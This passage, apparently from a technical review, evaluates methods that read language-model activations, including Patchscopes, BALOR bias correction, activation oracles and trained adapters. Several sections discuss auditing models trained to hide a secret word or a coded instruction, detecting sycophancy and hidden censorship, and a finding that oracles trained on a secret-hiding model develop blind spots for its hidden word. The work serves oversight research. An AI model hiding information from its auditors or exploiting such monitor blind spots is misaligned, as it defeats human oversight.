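A more serious objection is that the subject model also began as ordinary Llama. It probably still associated the name with Pakistan after its new training, and "My name is Mohammad Aziz" may have activated that association. The vector itself could then have encoded "Pakistan", and the reader would have described it correctly.

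Another experiment by Li and colleagues avoids this problem. They taught the reader a larger fantasy set, with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute, and took vectors from a subject model that knew nothing about it. A faithful reader should have scored zero, but the trained reader averaged 27% across the six attributes, and Patchscopes averaged 37%. When the subject model had also learned the facts, the averages were 24% and 35%, so its knowledge made no visible difference. The comparison is rough because the second test used people the reader hadn't seen in training, and because guessing among ten answers produces some correct ones. But the subject model couldn't have supplied the fantasy answers in the first test, so they must have come from the reader.

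The zeros on the original fantasy set are harder to interpret. The subject model had learned the facts, since it could complete "x is from" correctly for 86% of the people. But "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't require it to retrieve a country, so the vectors may not have contained one. On the larger fantasy set, a probe found the right answers for only 18% to 38% of new people, depending on the attribute. The methods failed, but the zeros don't show whether the reader missed the information or the vectors lacked it. Karvonen and colleagues report that their more broadly trained oracles do recover biographical facts that fine-tuning put into a model.

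Paraphrasing the template would not have revealed the problem on the shuffled set. "The home country of x" and "Where is x from?" should produce Pakistan just as "The country of origin for x" does, because the reader's association between the name and the country doesn't depend on the template. A control for the reader's knowledge has to use facts on which the reader and the subject model differ.

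### Thirty-two chances to be right

On two attributes of the shuffled set, Patchscopes seemed to do better. It found the favourite sport for 24% of people and the board game for 27%, compared with 3% and 0% for the text-only model. But the usual Patchscopes procedure puts each vector into every layer of the reader, 32 in this case, and accepts the item if any of the readouts contains the right answer. If each readout has an independent 1% chance of containing it by luck, the chance of at least one success is

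$$1 - 0.99^{32} \approx 0.275.$$

If its 32 readouts were independent, a reader that is wrong 99 times in 100 could therefore appear to be right for more than a quarter of the items. Real readouts are not independent, because neighbouring layers often produce similar text, and if all 32 were identical the chance would stay at 1%. The formula therefore gives an idea of how large the problem can be, but can't be used to estimate its size here.

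Li and colleagues emulated the procedure without vectors. They asked an ordinary Llama model each question 32 times with different random seeds, and counted an item as correct if any answer was right.

| Attribute (shuffled set) | Patchscopes | No vector, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 9% | 3% |
| Food | 0% | 0% |
| Drink | 1% | 0% |
| Music genre | 10% | 7% |
| Sport | 24% | 19% |
| Board game | 27% | 19% |

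Most of the apparent success on sports and games disappears. The remaining gaps are about four of the 72 people for sports and six for games, and the ordinary model was again at a disadvantage because it tended to write longer answers. A closer control would inject another person's vector into the same 32 layers and apply the same scoring, which would preserve the similarity between neighbouring layers and the style of the readouts.

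The same correction applies whenever a researcher tries several scales, layers or wordings and keeps the best result. The control must get the same number of attempts, or the researcher should choose one setting on separate data and score only that setting.

Searching for the answer as a string of letters also produces false hits. With Ministral, Patchscopes scored just above zero on the fantasy set, but Li and colleagues found that the matched "answer" was part of a longer word in the readout.

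### Swapping two vectors

A swap test uses two vectors for which the right answers differ. The template and the possible answers stay fixed, and only the vector changes. Suppose $a$ is right for vector $v_a$ and $b$ is right for $v_b$. The effect of the swap is

$$S = \log\frac{p(a \mid T, v_a)}{p(b \mid T, v_a)} - \log\frac{p(a \mid T, v_b)}{p(b \mid T, v_b)}.$$

The template's own preference for $a$ or $b$ appears in both terms and cancels. In an invented version of the car-wash case, the reader gives "walk" a probability of 0.4 and "drive" 0.6 when the vector comes from a response that recommends walking. When the vector comes from a response that recommends driving, the probabilities are 0.1 for "walk" and 0.9 for "drive". The reader writes "drive" both times, but $S$ is about 1.8, so the vectors shifted its probabilities in the right direction.

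*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang) applies the idea to Concept Lens, a method that ranks candidate phrases instead of writing a free description. It collects the phrases, computes a direction for each, and ranks them by how well their directions match the vector under study. The test prompts require an intermediate concept that they don't name. For instance, to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, a model should first identify the object as a black hole.

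Gong, Huang and Wang paired prompts that involve the same relation but require different concepts. For each pair, they merged the two lists of candidates and kept the merged list and its directions fixed. They then ranked the candidates once with the prompt's own vector and once with its partner's. The table shows how often the right concept reached the top ten.

| Model | Own vector | Partner's vector |
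|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 88.2% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 65.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 73.5% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.0% | 4.2% |

The merged lists had at most 50 candidates, so a random order would put the right concept in the top ten at least 20% of the time. The ranking clearly depended on the vector, because the partner's vector put the right concept there much less often, presumably by favouring the partner's concept and others like it.

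These figures come from favourable cases. A pair counted only if the method had already proposed the right concept for both prompts, which left between 98 and 204 of the 1,200 pairs, depending on the model. Gong, Huang and Wang also chose the layers from earlier runs that gave a clear signal. The test still compares the two vectors fairly, but it doesn't show how often the method would find an unknown concept.

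Passing a swap test also doesn't mean that the vector adds anything to the prompt's text. Gong, Huang and Wang ranked candidates by how likely the model was to write them after reading the prompt, without using the vector. On the three largest models, the right concept reached the top ten in 82% to 88% of cases, only two to four percentage points less than with Concept Lens. Concept Lens took its best rank from between 32 and 52 layers on those models, while the text-only ranking had one attempt. On the two smaller models, Concept Lens had a much larger lead, at 28 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 14 for Gemma.

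A reader that relies on its own knowledge can also pass a swap test. If the vector for Mohammad Aziz gives "Pakistan" and the vector for a Japanese name gives "Japan", the answers follow the vectors perfectly, even if the subject model has learned something else about both people. Li and colleagues suggest that future work use a stricter version, with inputs on which the subject model and the reader give different answers. If the reader switches to the subject model's answer when given that model's vector, the reader's own knowledge isn't enough to explain the answer.

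## Subtracting the template's bias from the answer

Null vectors and swaps can show that a readout reflects the template or the reader's own knowledge, but they don't correct the readout. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to do so. In their main example, the source text is "Here is a purple broccoli". They inject the vector for "broccoli" into the template "The color of x is green or purple?", and the reader still answers "green".

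### Nouns with a usual colour

To measure how often this happens, they took 1,202 object names from an image dataset and looked up which colours occur with each name in RedPajama, an open imitation of the Llama models' training data. They removed 56 names that had no usable colour, such as "Internet". For each remaining name, they treated the most frequent colour as the usual answer and the second most frequent as the rare one. They then asked four models in ordinary text to choose between the two colours, once in each order. If a model chose the usual colour both times, the name went into the biased part of that model's dataset, and otherwise into the unbiased part. The biased part has 166 names for Llama 2 7B, 344 for Llama 3.2 1B, 483 for Llama 3 8B and 516 for Qwen3 4B.

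Three other tasks have only a biased part, drawn from existing lists of stereotypes. They cover gender ("he" or "she" for occupations, names, character traits and degree subjects), culture (a person's birthplace or religion) and age ("young" or "old" for occupations). These tasks are small, with 106, 62 and 45 examples respectively before any filtering. On Llama 3.2 1B, the gender scores are all close to multiples of one thirtieth, so they probably come from about 30 readouts.

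The source text always states the rare answer. Gong and colleagues' score, the show rate, is the share of readouts that give this answer, averaged over both orders of the options.

On colours, the show rate was on average 18.84% lower in the biased part than in the unbiased part, and the drop ranged from 11.84% to 28.47% depending on the model. The text doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or fractions of the unbiased rate, but points seem more likely, because the paper also describes as "relative" a gain that its own results show is in points. The four show rates in the biased part average 37%, so the unbiased average would be about 56% if the drop is in points and roughly 46% if it is a ratio. Either way, the reader found the stated colour only about half the time on nouns without a strong prior, even though it had just two options. The prior lowers the show rate, but it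 can't be the only reason that Patchscopes did badly here.

The comparison also makes the harm look larger than it is. The unbiased part includes every noun for which the model didn't consistently choose the usual colour, so it can include nouns for which it consistently chose the rare one, where the prior favours the right answer.

Gong and colleagues attribute the bias to word statistics. When the gap in frequency between a noun's two colours grows by one standard deviation, the odds that the model is biased rise by a factor of 5.7 to 9.3. But the gap predicts bias poorly for individual nouns, with an AUC of only about 0.6. They present this as a causal analysis, though a regression on observed frequencies establishes only a correlation.

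### The correction

Their method, BALOR (Bias Alignment through Logit Recalibration), runs the reader twice. The first run uses the template $T$ with the vector $v$ in place. The second uses a contrast prompt $T^*$, which is the same template with the original noun written out and no injection: "The color of broccoli is green or purple?" BALOR then combines the logits of every possible next token $y$:

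$$\ell_{\text{new}}(y) = (1+\alpha)\,\ell(y \mid T, v) - \alpha\,\ell(y \mid T^*).$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, and $\alpha = 0$ means no correction. The following invented example uses $\alpha = 1$ and ignores all tokens except the two colours.

| Run | Green | Purple | Probability of purple |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the vector | 5 | 4.5 | 0.38 |
| Contrast prompt | 5 | 2 | 0.05 |
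| Corrected | 2 × 5 − 5 = 5 | 2 × 4.5 − 2 = 7 | 0.88 |

Log-odds make it easier to see what the correction does. Write $L_v$ for the log-odds of purple over green with the vector, and $L_*$ for the same quantity under the contrast prompt. Rearranging the formula gives

$$L_{\text{new}} = L_* + (1+\alpha)(L_v - L_*).$$

In the example, $L_*$ is −3 and $L_v$ is −0.5, so the shift is 2.5 and the corrected log-odds are −3 + 2 × 2.5 = 2. Despite the minus sign in BALOR's formula, the correction leaves the bias of −3 in place and doubles the shift so that it outweighs the bias. Any $\alpha$ above 0.2 would have changed the answer. Gong and colleagues prove that a large enough $\alpha$ will always make an answer win if its odds are better with the vector than under the contrast prompt.

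The choice of contrast prompt is the most useful part of the method. The prompt contains the word "broccoli", unlike the comparison run in Chen and colleagues' relevancy score, so it also brings out the reader's own association between broccoli and green. Li and colleagues' example of Mohammad Aziz would make a good test case, since their reader would probably also place him in Pakistan if it were given his name in plain text.

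For answers longer than one token, BALOR repeats the calculation at every step. In its shared mode, which Gong and colleagues recommend, both runs continue from the same corrected token. In its divided mode, the contrast run continues with its own choice, so the two texts diverge and the subtraction starts to compare different sentences. In both modes, the second run doubles the computation, as *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) notes for the same formula on ordinary text, but this rarely matters for a few hundred short readouts.

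### Choosing the layer

For each model, Gong and colleagues take the vector from one layer and inject it at the same layer. They choose that layer with two scores. For the first, they apply the logit lens at each layer and measure how far the model's vectors favour the stated colour over the usual one, which indicates whether the layer already holds the information. The second measures whether the answer still depends on that information. A probe learns a direction for each colour, and the score is the absolute cosine between that direction and the gradient of the right answer's log-probability with respect to the injected vector.

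After rescaling both scores to lie between 0 and 1, they weighted the first by 0.8 and the second by 0.2. They picked these weights because they gave the best results, but the choice can't have mattered much, since only two or three layers per model came first under any weighting. The best layers were 13 for Llama 2 7B, 11 for Llama 3.2 1B, 21 for Llama 3 8B and 24 for Qwen3 4B. A bigger limitation is that both scores require knowing the right answer. For a vector of unknown meaning, a researcher would have to choose the layer using known examples and hope that it also works for the new vector.

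### Scores on the biased questions

The table gives the show rate in percent, first for plain Patchscopes and then for BALOR in shared mode. The first four rows use the two-option question. The remaining rows use a list of examples, such as "The color of [another noun] is [its rare colour]", followed by "the color of x is", which the reader completes freely.

| Template and task | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 4B |
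|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options, colour | 37 → 49 | 39 → 72 | 23 → 56 | 48 → 73 |
| Options, gender | 24 → 46 | 3 → 60 | 0 → 54 | 35 → 76 |
| Options, culture | 37 → 54 | 36 → 58 | 10 → 40 | 46 → 74 |
| Options, age | 50 → 70 | 50 → 50 | 67 → 71 | 57 → 78 |
| Examples, colour | 5 → 52 | 14 → 70 | 11 → 48 | 18 → 69 |
| Examples, gender | 35 → 38 | 7 → 27 | 12 → 29 | 26 → 41 |
| Examples, culture | 11 → 55 | 0 → 41 | 15 → 37 | 9 → 62 |
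| Examples, age | 56 → 80 | 0 → 64 | 17 → 90 | 39 → 87 |

The score rises in 31 of the 32 cases. The paper reports a relative improvement of up to 33%. That figure matches the largest gain on two-option colour questions, from 23.4% to 56.4% on Llama 3 8B, but this is a gain of 33 percentage points, or 141% in relative terms. The largest gain in the table is 72 points, for age on the same model with examples.

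The corrected scores are less impressive than the gains. In four of the 16 two-option cases, the corrected reader scores 50% or less. A reader that always picks the first option scores exactly 50%, because the show rate averages both orders of the options. Llama 3.2 1B may be doing this on age, with or without the correction.

The baselines for BALOR were three written instructions, fine-tuning and a steering method. One instruction was to use only internal evidence and exclude background knowledge. On the gender question with examples, it raised Llama 2 7B to 82%, compared with 38% for BALOR, and it also beat BALOR on Llama 3 8B. But on the two-option gender question, it lowered Qwen3 4B from 35% to 9%. Such an instruction is easy to try, but its effect is hard to predict. Fine-tuning was a weak baseline for a test about vegetables because its 1,507 training pairs were about social stereotypes.

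BALOR also had an advantage in tuning. Gong and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 4 on the colour questions. Shared mode beat plain Patchscopes throughout that range, with peak gains of 12 to 33 points across the models, whereas divided mode sometimes did worse than no correction. They don't state which $\alpha$ produced the main results, but the colour gains there run from 12.3 to 33.0 points, the same range as the peaks, so the main results probably use the $\alpha$ that worked best on the test nouns themselves. Varying the sampling temperature from 0 to 1.6 made no significant difference in shared mode.

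### What the correction does to a weak vector

The right answer in this test is always the rare one, so a method that ignored the vector and reversed the model's preference would score 100%. BALOR uses the vector, but it can also reverse the preference when the vector is weak. The next invented example keeps the contrast prompt at −3 and $\alpha$ at 1.

| Source of the vector | Log-odds of purple | Corrected log-odds | Corrected answer |
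|---|---|---|---|
| "Here is a purple broccoli" | −0.5 | 2 | Purple |
| "Here is a green broccoli", clear vector | −3.5 | −4 | Green |
| "Here is a green broccoli", weak vector | −1 | 1 | Purple |
| A vector with no information | 0 | 3 | Purple |

In the third row, the correction changes the reader's answer from right to wrong. The vector identifies broccoli less clearly than the written word does, so the preference for green is weaker than under the contrast prompt. BALOR treats that weaker preference as evidence for purple. In the last row, an empty vector produces "purple" with probability 0.95.

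Weak vectors are a realistic concern with these settings because Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and the injection comes at layer 21. By then, the words after the placeholder have already drawn on the letter "x", and they have few layers left to draw on the vector. In the contrast prompt, they can draw on the word "broccoli" from the first layer. The results don't show how much of BALOR's gain comes from this difference, because Gong and colleagues tested the correction only on the biased part, where the source text contradicts the usual association.

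A similar problem occurs with ordinary text, where models can rely on their memory instead of a document they are given. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced the same formula to correct this, with the document in place of BALOR's vector. When the document contained an altered answer, the correction raised LLaMA 30B's accuracy from 9.6% to 37.7%. Most models also improved on unaltered questions, but the two FLAN-T5 models, which had already trained on those questions, lost 1.5 and 3 points.

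In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) then tested questions where the document is wrong and the model's memory is right. Existing corrections scored below 6% on these questions. They prove that no fixed correction strength suits both this case and the reverse, and propose amplifying the document's influence only when the document makes the model more confident. This raised the score to between 16% and 33% without losses elsewhere.

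Their rule would not correct the broccoli answer. The reader gives its top answer a probability of 0.62 with the vector and 0.95 under the contrast prompt. The rule would therefore choose a compromise between the two runs, and any compromise would favour green because both runs do. The two runs don't contain enough information to distinguish a faint purple from a weak vector.

It would help to add a third run as the baseline, using the vector for "broccoli" from a neutral text such as "Here is a broccoli", injected at the same layer. Both runs would then have the same weakness, and most of it should cancel. The test also needs source texts that agree with the usual colour. Jiang and colleagues' benchmark separately scores cases where the document corrects the model, misleads it, or agrees with it. Interpretation has no exact equivalent of a misleading document, because a researcher wants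 to know what information the vector carries even if that information is false. An empty vector could replace the misleading document.

### Vectors that have no original word

BALOR needs a word for its contrast prompt, but an SAE feature or a steering vector doesn't come with one. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) dealt with the same question of what to insert, for prompts that contain a few solved examples. Reversing the order of two examples lowered a small GPT-3 model's accuracy on film reviews from 88.5% to 51.3%. To correct for a prompt's bias, the paper estimates it by running the prompt with a content-free input such as "N/A". In one test on film reviews, this raised accuracy from 66.5% to 74.2%. Combining three such inputs raised it to 79.0%, but using the word "the" raised it to only 69.1%.

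A blank input can also add its own bias. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a prompt that asks whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the sentence and the question, the model leans towards "yes", apparently because the two texts match.

Classifier-free guidance is a method from image generation. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) gives the version for language models, which is BALOR's formula with $\gamma = 1 + \alpha$. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried guidance without success, using the average word embedding as the blank. At scales above 2, it made their results worse. They also tried the average embedding as a reference when choosing the injection scale, but it worked no better than plain entropy.

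One likely reason is that the question is open-ended. A colour question has two plausible answers, but "The meaning of the word X is" can continue with almost any token, and the subtraction applies to all of them. Suppose an irrelevant token has a logit of −2 with the vector and −12 without it. At $\alpha = 1$ its corrected logit is 8, which is higher than purple's 7 in the first example. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* therefore blocks tokens that are very unlikely in the ordinary run, but BALOR's formula does not. The average embedding is also a poor baseline for a feature, because subtracting it removes what a typical word would produce, and a feature may not behave like a word. The average readout over many other features from the same layer would be a closer match.

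### Correcting or rewriting

Rewriting the template is better than subtracting its bias when the bias comes from a part of the template that the question doesn't need. Deleting that part, as Nguyen did with "word" in the definition template, removes the cause of the bias and works for any vector.

Rewording the prompt will not stop a reader from associating broccoli with green. Correcting the answer for this bias makes more sense, provided that the possible answers are few and known, the logits are available, and a suitable baseline exists.

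Some errors can be corrected without either remedy. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, asked oracles to name a secret word that another model had learned. Almost every wrong answer was outside the list of 20 candidates, often a word from the question such as "secret". Scoring only the 20 candidates raised accuracy from 41% to 65% on Qwen3 8B and from 22% to 59% on Gemma 2 9B, without subtracting a baseline. This works when the wrong answers are outside the list, so it would not help with the broccoli example, where the wrong answer is one of the options.

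The most thorough way to rewrite the prompt is to remove the question. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) train a model to reconstruct the source text from a vector under one fixed instruction. A separate model then answers questions from the reconstruction alone. The first model writes the reconstruction before anyone asks about colour, so the options "green or purple" can't influence it. Their method beat the best question-answering reader by up to 17 points on the gist of a text and 9 on details. However, the same model that supplied the training rewards also graded the results, and in the best settings about a third of the reconstructions were at least half repetition. The reconstructing model also has its own associations, so it could still describe a purple broccoli as green.

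Anyone who corrects a readout should choose $\alpha$ on separate examples with known answers, and the usual answer should be correct for at least half of them. For a two-answer question, it is simpler to report $L_v$ and $L_*$ themselves. They contain everything that went into the correction, so readers can see whether "purple" came from a strong shift or a large $\alpha$.

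## Using a reader trained to answer questions

A reader trained to answer questions about vectors should depend less on how the questions are phrased, but its training covers only certain questions. Li and colleagues tested a reader trained on LatentQA, and some of its answers still changed when they reworded the template.

The activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues learn from a wider mix of about a million examples.

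| Training task | Examples | Typical question | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a system prompt | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? | Formal and professional |
| Yes/no classification | 336,000 | Is this a negative review? | Yes |
| Prediction of nearby text | 600,000 | Can you predict the next 12 tokens that come after this? | The 12 tokens |

The only open-ended questions in the training mix are about system prompts, the hidden instructions that give a chat model its role. They make up about one in sixteen examples. A question about whether a review is positive resembles a third of the training data, while a question about why a model is hesitating in the middle of a calculation resembles almost none of it.

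The yes/no task offers the most protection against the effects of wording. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 20 paraphrases of each question, so the oracle learns to give the same answer to all of them. "Yes" and "No" are right about equally often, but this balance didn't prevent the tendency Bauer and colleagues found to answer "No" to unfamiliar questions. No task trains the oracle to indicate when it can't tell, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often answers even when its confidence is low.

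### Facts that the prompt doesn't contain

To test whether oracles can report information that isn't in the text, Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the shuffled PersonaQA set, with 100 invented people, and fine-tuned three open models on its biographies. The oracles had been trained only on the original models, so they had never seen the biographies or a vector from a fine-tuned model.

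When asked questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?", the oracles were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for the same readers without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but narrower training did about as well on that model. Often only three to five people share an answer, so repeating one typical answer would score no better than the untrained reader, though some answers may be more popular. Asking the same questions with other people's vectors would show how much popularity contributes to the oracles' accuracy.

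The subject models' own answers also depended on the wording. In ordinary text, they correctly answered over 80% of open questions such as "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?" but only about 55% of yes/no questions such as "Is Maria Silva's favorite sport hockey?", where guessing would give 50%. The Llama and Qwen oracles did better on these yes/no questions than the subject models. Someone who checked an oracle's answer by asking the subject model the same yes/no question could therefore wrongly conclude that the oracle had made it up.

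Three other tests used models trained to keep a secret:

| Secret | Question to the oracle | Oracle | Best earlier interpretability tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word | What is the secret word in this text? | 21% | 4% |
| A coded instruction | What does the extra hidden instruction say exactly, word for word? | 59% | 52% |
| The user's gender | Answer with 'Male' or 'Female' only. What gender is most likely being referred to? | 97% | Lower |

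Each question reveals to the oracle that there is something to find and what kind of thing it is. This is fair in a benchmark, but an auditor may not know either of these things. A fourth test applied a much more neutral question, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?", to the difference between a fine-tuned model's vectors and the original's. An automated auditor then used the answers to guess what the fine-tuning had been about. It typically identified the field, such as finance, but not that the advice was harmful. An earlier method did equally well.

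Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each secret and chose the better one on separate validation prompts. This is a sound way to measure what a trained reader can do, but they list only the chosen questions, so the results don't show how much worse the other wording did. The choice of vectors did matter. For a reader trained only on system-prompt questions, using the vector at the token that opens the assistant's reply, instead of the vectors at all the tokens, raised the score on the secret word from 4.4% to 21.6%.

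### BANANA and the missing fish

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tried the public oracles on the reasoning of Qwen3 32B. They took vectors from the middle of its work on maths, physics and logic problems, and asked the oracles questions such as "Is the model uncertain about something?". Claude Opus classified 49.4% of 77 answers as vague or generic. One frequent answer was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, a description that would fit most arithmetic.

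The specific answers were sometimes worse. In one problem, the model was counting the ways to arrange plates in a circle. When asked "Is the model considering alternatives?", the oracle replied "the different arrangements of the letters in the word 'BANANA'". In another, the model was working out how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan. When asked "Is the model missing any information?", the oracle answered that the model lacked the number of fish caught on the first day.

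BANANA is a common textbook example for counting arrangements with repeated items. The vectors probably contained information about the type of problem, and the oracle supplied an example from its own knowledge. Some versions of the question made this more likely by adding "If yes, what information specifically?", which asks for a detail even if the vectors contain none. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), the conference version of the study, also reports that oracles hallucinate confidently when pushed to be specific.

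An arithmetic test shows the influence of wording more directly. Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen a calculation and took vectors before it wrote the answer. They report results for four problems, with true answers from −8369 to 2408. When the oracle was asked whether the model was about to produce a number, it answered 10 every time. When it was asked what the model was planning to answer, it gave 12 for two problems and 123456789 for a third. Its answers evidently depended more on the wording of the question than on the calculation. Jakkli and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether the right number was among the oracle's next most likely answers.

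### The vector or the words around it

Most of an oracle's training is text recovery, so a correct answer about a model's reasoning may just repeat nearby words. Jakkli and colleagues tested this on points where Qwen was about to backtrack (question or abandon its current approach). About 10% of the oracle's answers gave a correct and specific reason. After they removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained.

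They then changed an earlier step in the reasoning without changing the tokens that supplied the vectors. The oracle gave the new reason in 8 of 15 cases, and each time it repeated a keyword that stood just before those tokens.

A stricter test used 25 pairs of problems, each with a complete and an incomplete version. For example, one version might give a pool's length and width, and the other only its area. Jakkli and colleagues found 54 neutral phrases in the reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and placed each one in the reasoning about both versions. The oracle reported missing information for 59% of the phrases when the problem was complete and 57% when it was incomplete. It gave the same answer for both versions for 53 of the 54 phrases, and it almost never identified what was missing.

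This is good evidence that the oracle's verdict followed the words, but weaker evidence that the oracle overlooked something, because the vectors for such bland phrases may not encode that the problem is incomplete. A probe trained on the same vectors could help settle whether they do.

The published results on sycophancy conflict. Jakkli and colleagues found AUCs of at most about 0.60, while Bauer and colleagues measured 0.83 on a similar task. Bauer and colleagues attribute the earlier result largely to the habit of answering "No". That habit should barely affect AUC, so it can explain the earlier figures only if Jakkli and colleagues computed them from the written answers instead of the probabilities. Their test also used a larger model and only 20 prompts, so the disagreement could have other causes.

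An oracle can also answer correctly from its own knowledge. Jakkli and colleagues asked oracles whether Qwen was hiding information about three topics that are censored in China. The oracles detected censorship in 5 of 9 answers with vectors and 7 of 9 without them. Nine answers are too few to show that the vectors made things worse, but the oracles didn't need them to detect censorship. The conference version recommends a run without vectors as a standard check.

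That check misses a subtler problem, which Anthropic describes in its account of activation oracles. A subject model may represent several clues that a user is Irish without having inferred it. The oracle could make that inference itself from the clues. Its answer would be right about the user but wrong about what the subject model had inferred. The check wouldn't reveal this error, because the answer would disappear without the vectors, just as a faithful answer would.

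Oracles did better on tasks close to their training. When asked to predict earlier tokens in a chain of reasoning, one oracle scored 0.45 on a measure of overlap, while a language model that received the same tokens as text scored 0.20. When asked to choose among four possible reasons for backtracking, the oracle was right 66% of the time and the text-only model 47%. This test had only 15 questions, so the difference is three answers.

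The most convincing success came from steering. Jakkli and colleagues added a weak "pirate" vector to a model whose reply still looked normal. The oracle described the model as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea", a description that could hardly have come from the visible text.

### Changing what the oracle practises

Bauer and colleagues suspected that the LatentQA examples encourage vagueness and guessing, because many ask for details that the vectors may not contain. To make replacement examples, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from that part's vectors.

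The oracle's training and input also changed in three smaller ways. It is trained to predict nearby text in the model's own reasoning instead of in web pages, and it receives vectors from five neighbouring layers instead of one, injected at twice the strength.

They built AObench to measure the effect. Its 11 tasks include naming a secret word, detecting sycophancy and predicting whether a model is about to backtrack. One task injects vectors from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether the answers differ. On a scale where guessing scores zero, the new questions alone raised the overall score from 0.244 to 0.310, and all the changes together raised it to 0.435.

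The score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, with about six points of the gain coming from doubling the injection strength. The new questions had at first led to more hallucinations. Bauer and colleagues attribute this to more specific answers, which give a judge more to find wrong. The score also averages in tasks such as predicting hidden numbers, so it isn't a direct count of invented details. Specificity, adjusted for guessing, rose from 0.076 to 0.205, a large relative gain, but many answers are presumably still vague.

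Familiarity may explain part of the improvement, because the new training questions are about chains of reasoning, as are many of the AObench tasks. But scores rose on most of the individual tasks, which suggests familiarity isn't the whole explanation. In one early run, Bauer and colleagues trained a comparison model that received the preceding text instead of the vectors. It performed about as well as the oracle, though they don't consider this run strong evidence.

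### A word the oracle has learned not to say

Bersia and Gaintseva asked whether an oracle specializes in a model when trained on it. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They trained a separate oracle on each copy's vectors with the standard training questions. When examining the copies, they always asked the oracles, "What is the secret word in this text?"

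The table shows the results for copies that give hints about their word and had trained only on this game.

| Source of the oracle's training vectors | Exact word | Word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The oracle trained on the "leaf" model did worst, although it was supposed to be the specialist. It had trouble finding "leaf" but could still find "moon", even when one model was hiding both words. All the oracles did worse on copies trained to refuse questions about the secret, and the differences were smaller.

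The information did reach the oracle. When the subject model was giving a hint, a probe on the oracle's late-layer activity identified the word about 93% of the time, nearly as often as for the oracle trained on the original model. Undoing the training changes in layers 18 to 23 restored the word's probability the most. The oracles were often confident in a different word, so their confidence was little help in detecting errors.

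The hidden word probably left a trace in most of the training vectors but had nothing to do with the correct answers, so the oracle learned to ignore it. This explanation has not been tested. An oracle could likewise learn to ignore anything that is always present in a model's vectors, such as a persona.

An oracle's failure to mention a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent. An auditor should at least use an oracle trained on the original model instead of the suspect one. The study tested five words on one base model, using only one question. It is still unknown whether asking "Is the secret word leaf?" would get past the blind spot, but this would be easy to test.

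### Training a small adapter instead

A lighter method leaves the reader model and the template unchanged and trains only a small mapping, called an adapter, that converts the vector before injection. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues) uses a definition template, which is a prompt for the meaning of a reserved token, and injects the converted vector at the input embedding. Training adjusts the adapter until the reader model assigns a high probability to each vector's known label.

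Some of the labelled vectors are SAE features with automatic labels. The others represent almost 50,000 Wikipedia topics, each with several descriptions written by Claude. The table compares adapters trained on SAE features from Llama 3.1 8B. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the labels of new features.

| Adapter | Formula for vector $h$ | Trained numbers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $h$ | 0 | 4.83 |
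| Scale | $\alpha h$ | 1 | 4.54 |
| Scale and shift | $\alpha h + b$ | 4,097 | 1.79 |
| Scale, shift and a low-rank matrix | $\alpha h + UV^{\top}h + b$ | 528,000 | 1.62 |
| Full matrix and shift | $Wh + b$ | 16.8 million | 1.74 |

The full matrix largely memorised its training data, with a training loss of only 0.64. On the Wikipedia topics, whose vectors vary in far fewer directions, it worked best.

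About 85% of the improvement comes from the shift $b$, which is the same for every vector and so can't describe any particular one. The adapter may therefore mostly learn what labels look like. When Pepper and colleagues injected a zero vector, leaving only $b$, the Wikipedia adapter wrote "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin", and an adapter trained on SAE features wrote "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives". Both descriptions are fluent even though there was nothing to describe, so the adapter has its own prior, which adds to the template's.

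But the adapter also conveys what is in the vector. Pepper and colleagues used each description to search for the right topic among all 50,000. Giving the same description for every vector would find only one topic, so an adapter that learned only style would score close to zero. The scale-and-shift adapter found the right topic 79.4% of the time and the full-matrix adapter 93.7%, compared with 1.3% for the untrained method. The shift apparently helps the reader make use of the vector.

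In another control, which separated style from content, Pepper and colleagues trained an adapter on labels written entirely in capitals. At moderate injection scales, it described a feature related to event handling in code as "EVENT HANDLING AND CALLBACKS IN PROGRAMMING". Across 1,000 features, all the descriptions were in capitals at the lowest scale, where the shift dominates, but most were inaccurate. Accuracy was highest at intermediate scales, and only 1.4% of descriptions were in capitals at the highest scale.

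A description succeeded if a model, asked to write text that fits it, produced text that activated the feature. On Llama 3.3 70B, the adapter's descriptions succeeded 69.7% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the labels it had trained on, or 60.4% with five paraphrases added to choose from. On Gemma 2 9B, the best adapter only matched the paraphrased labels.

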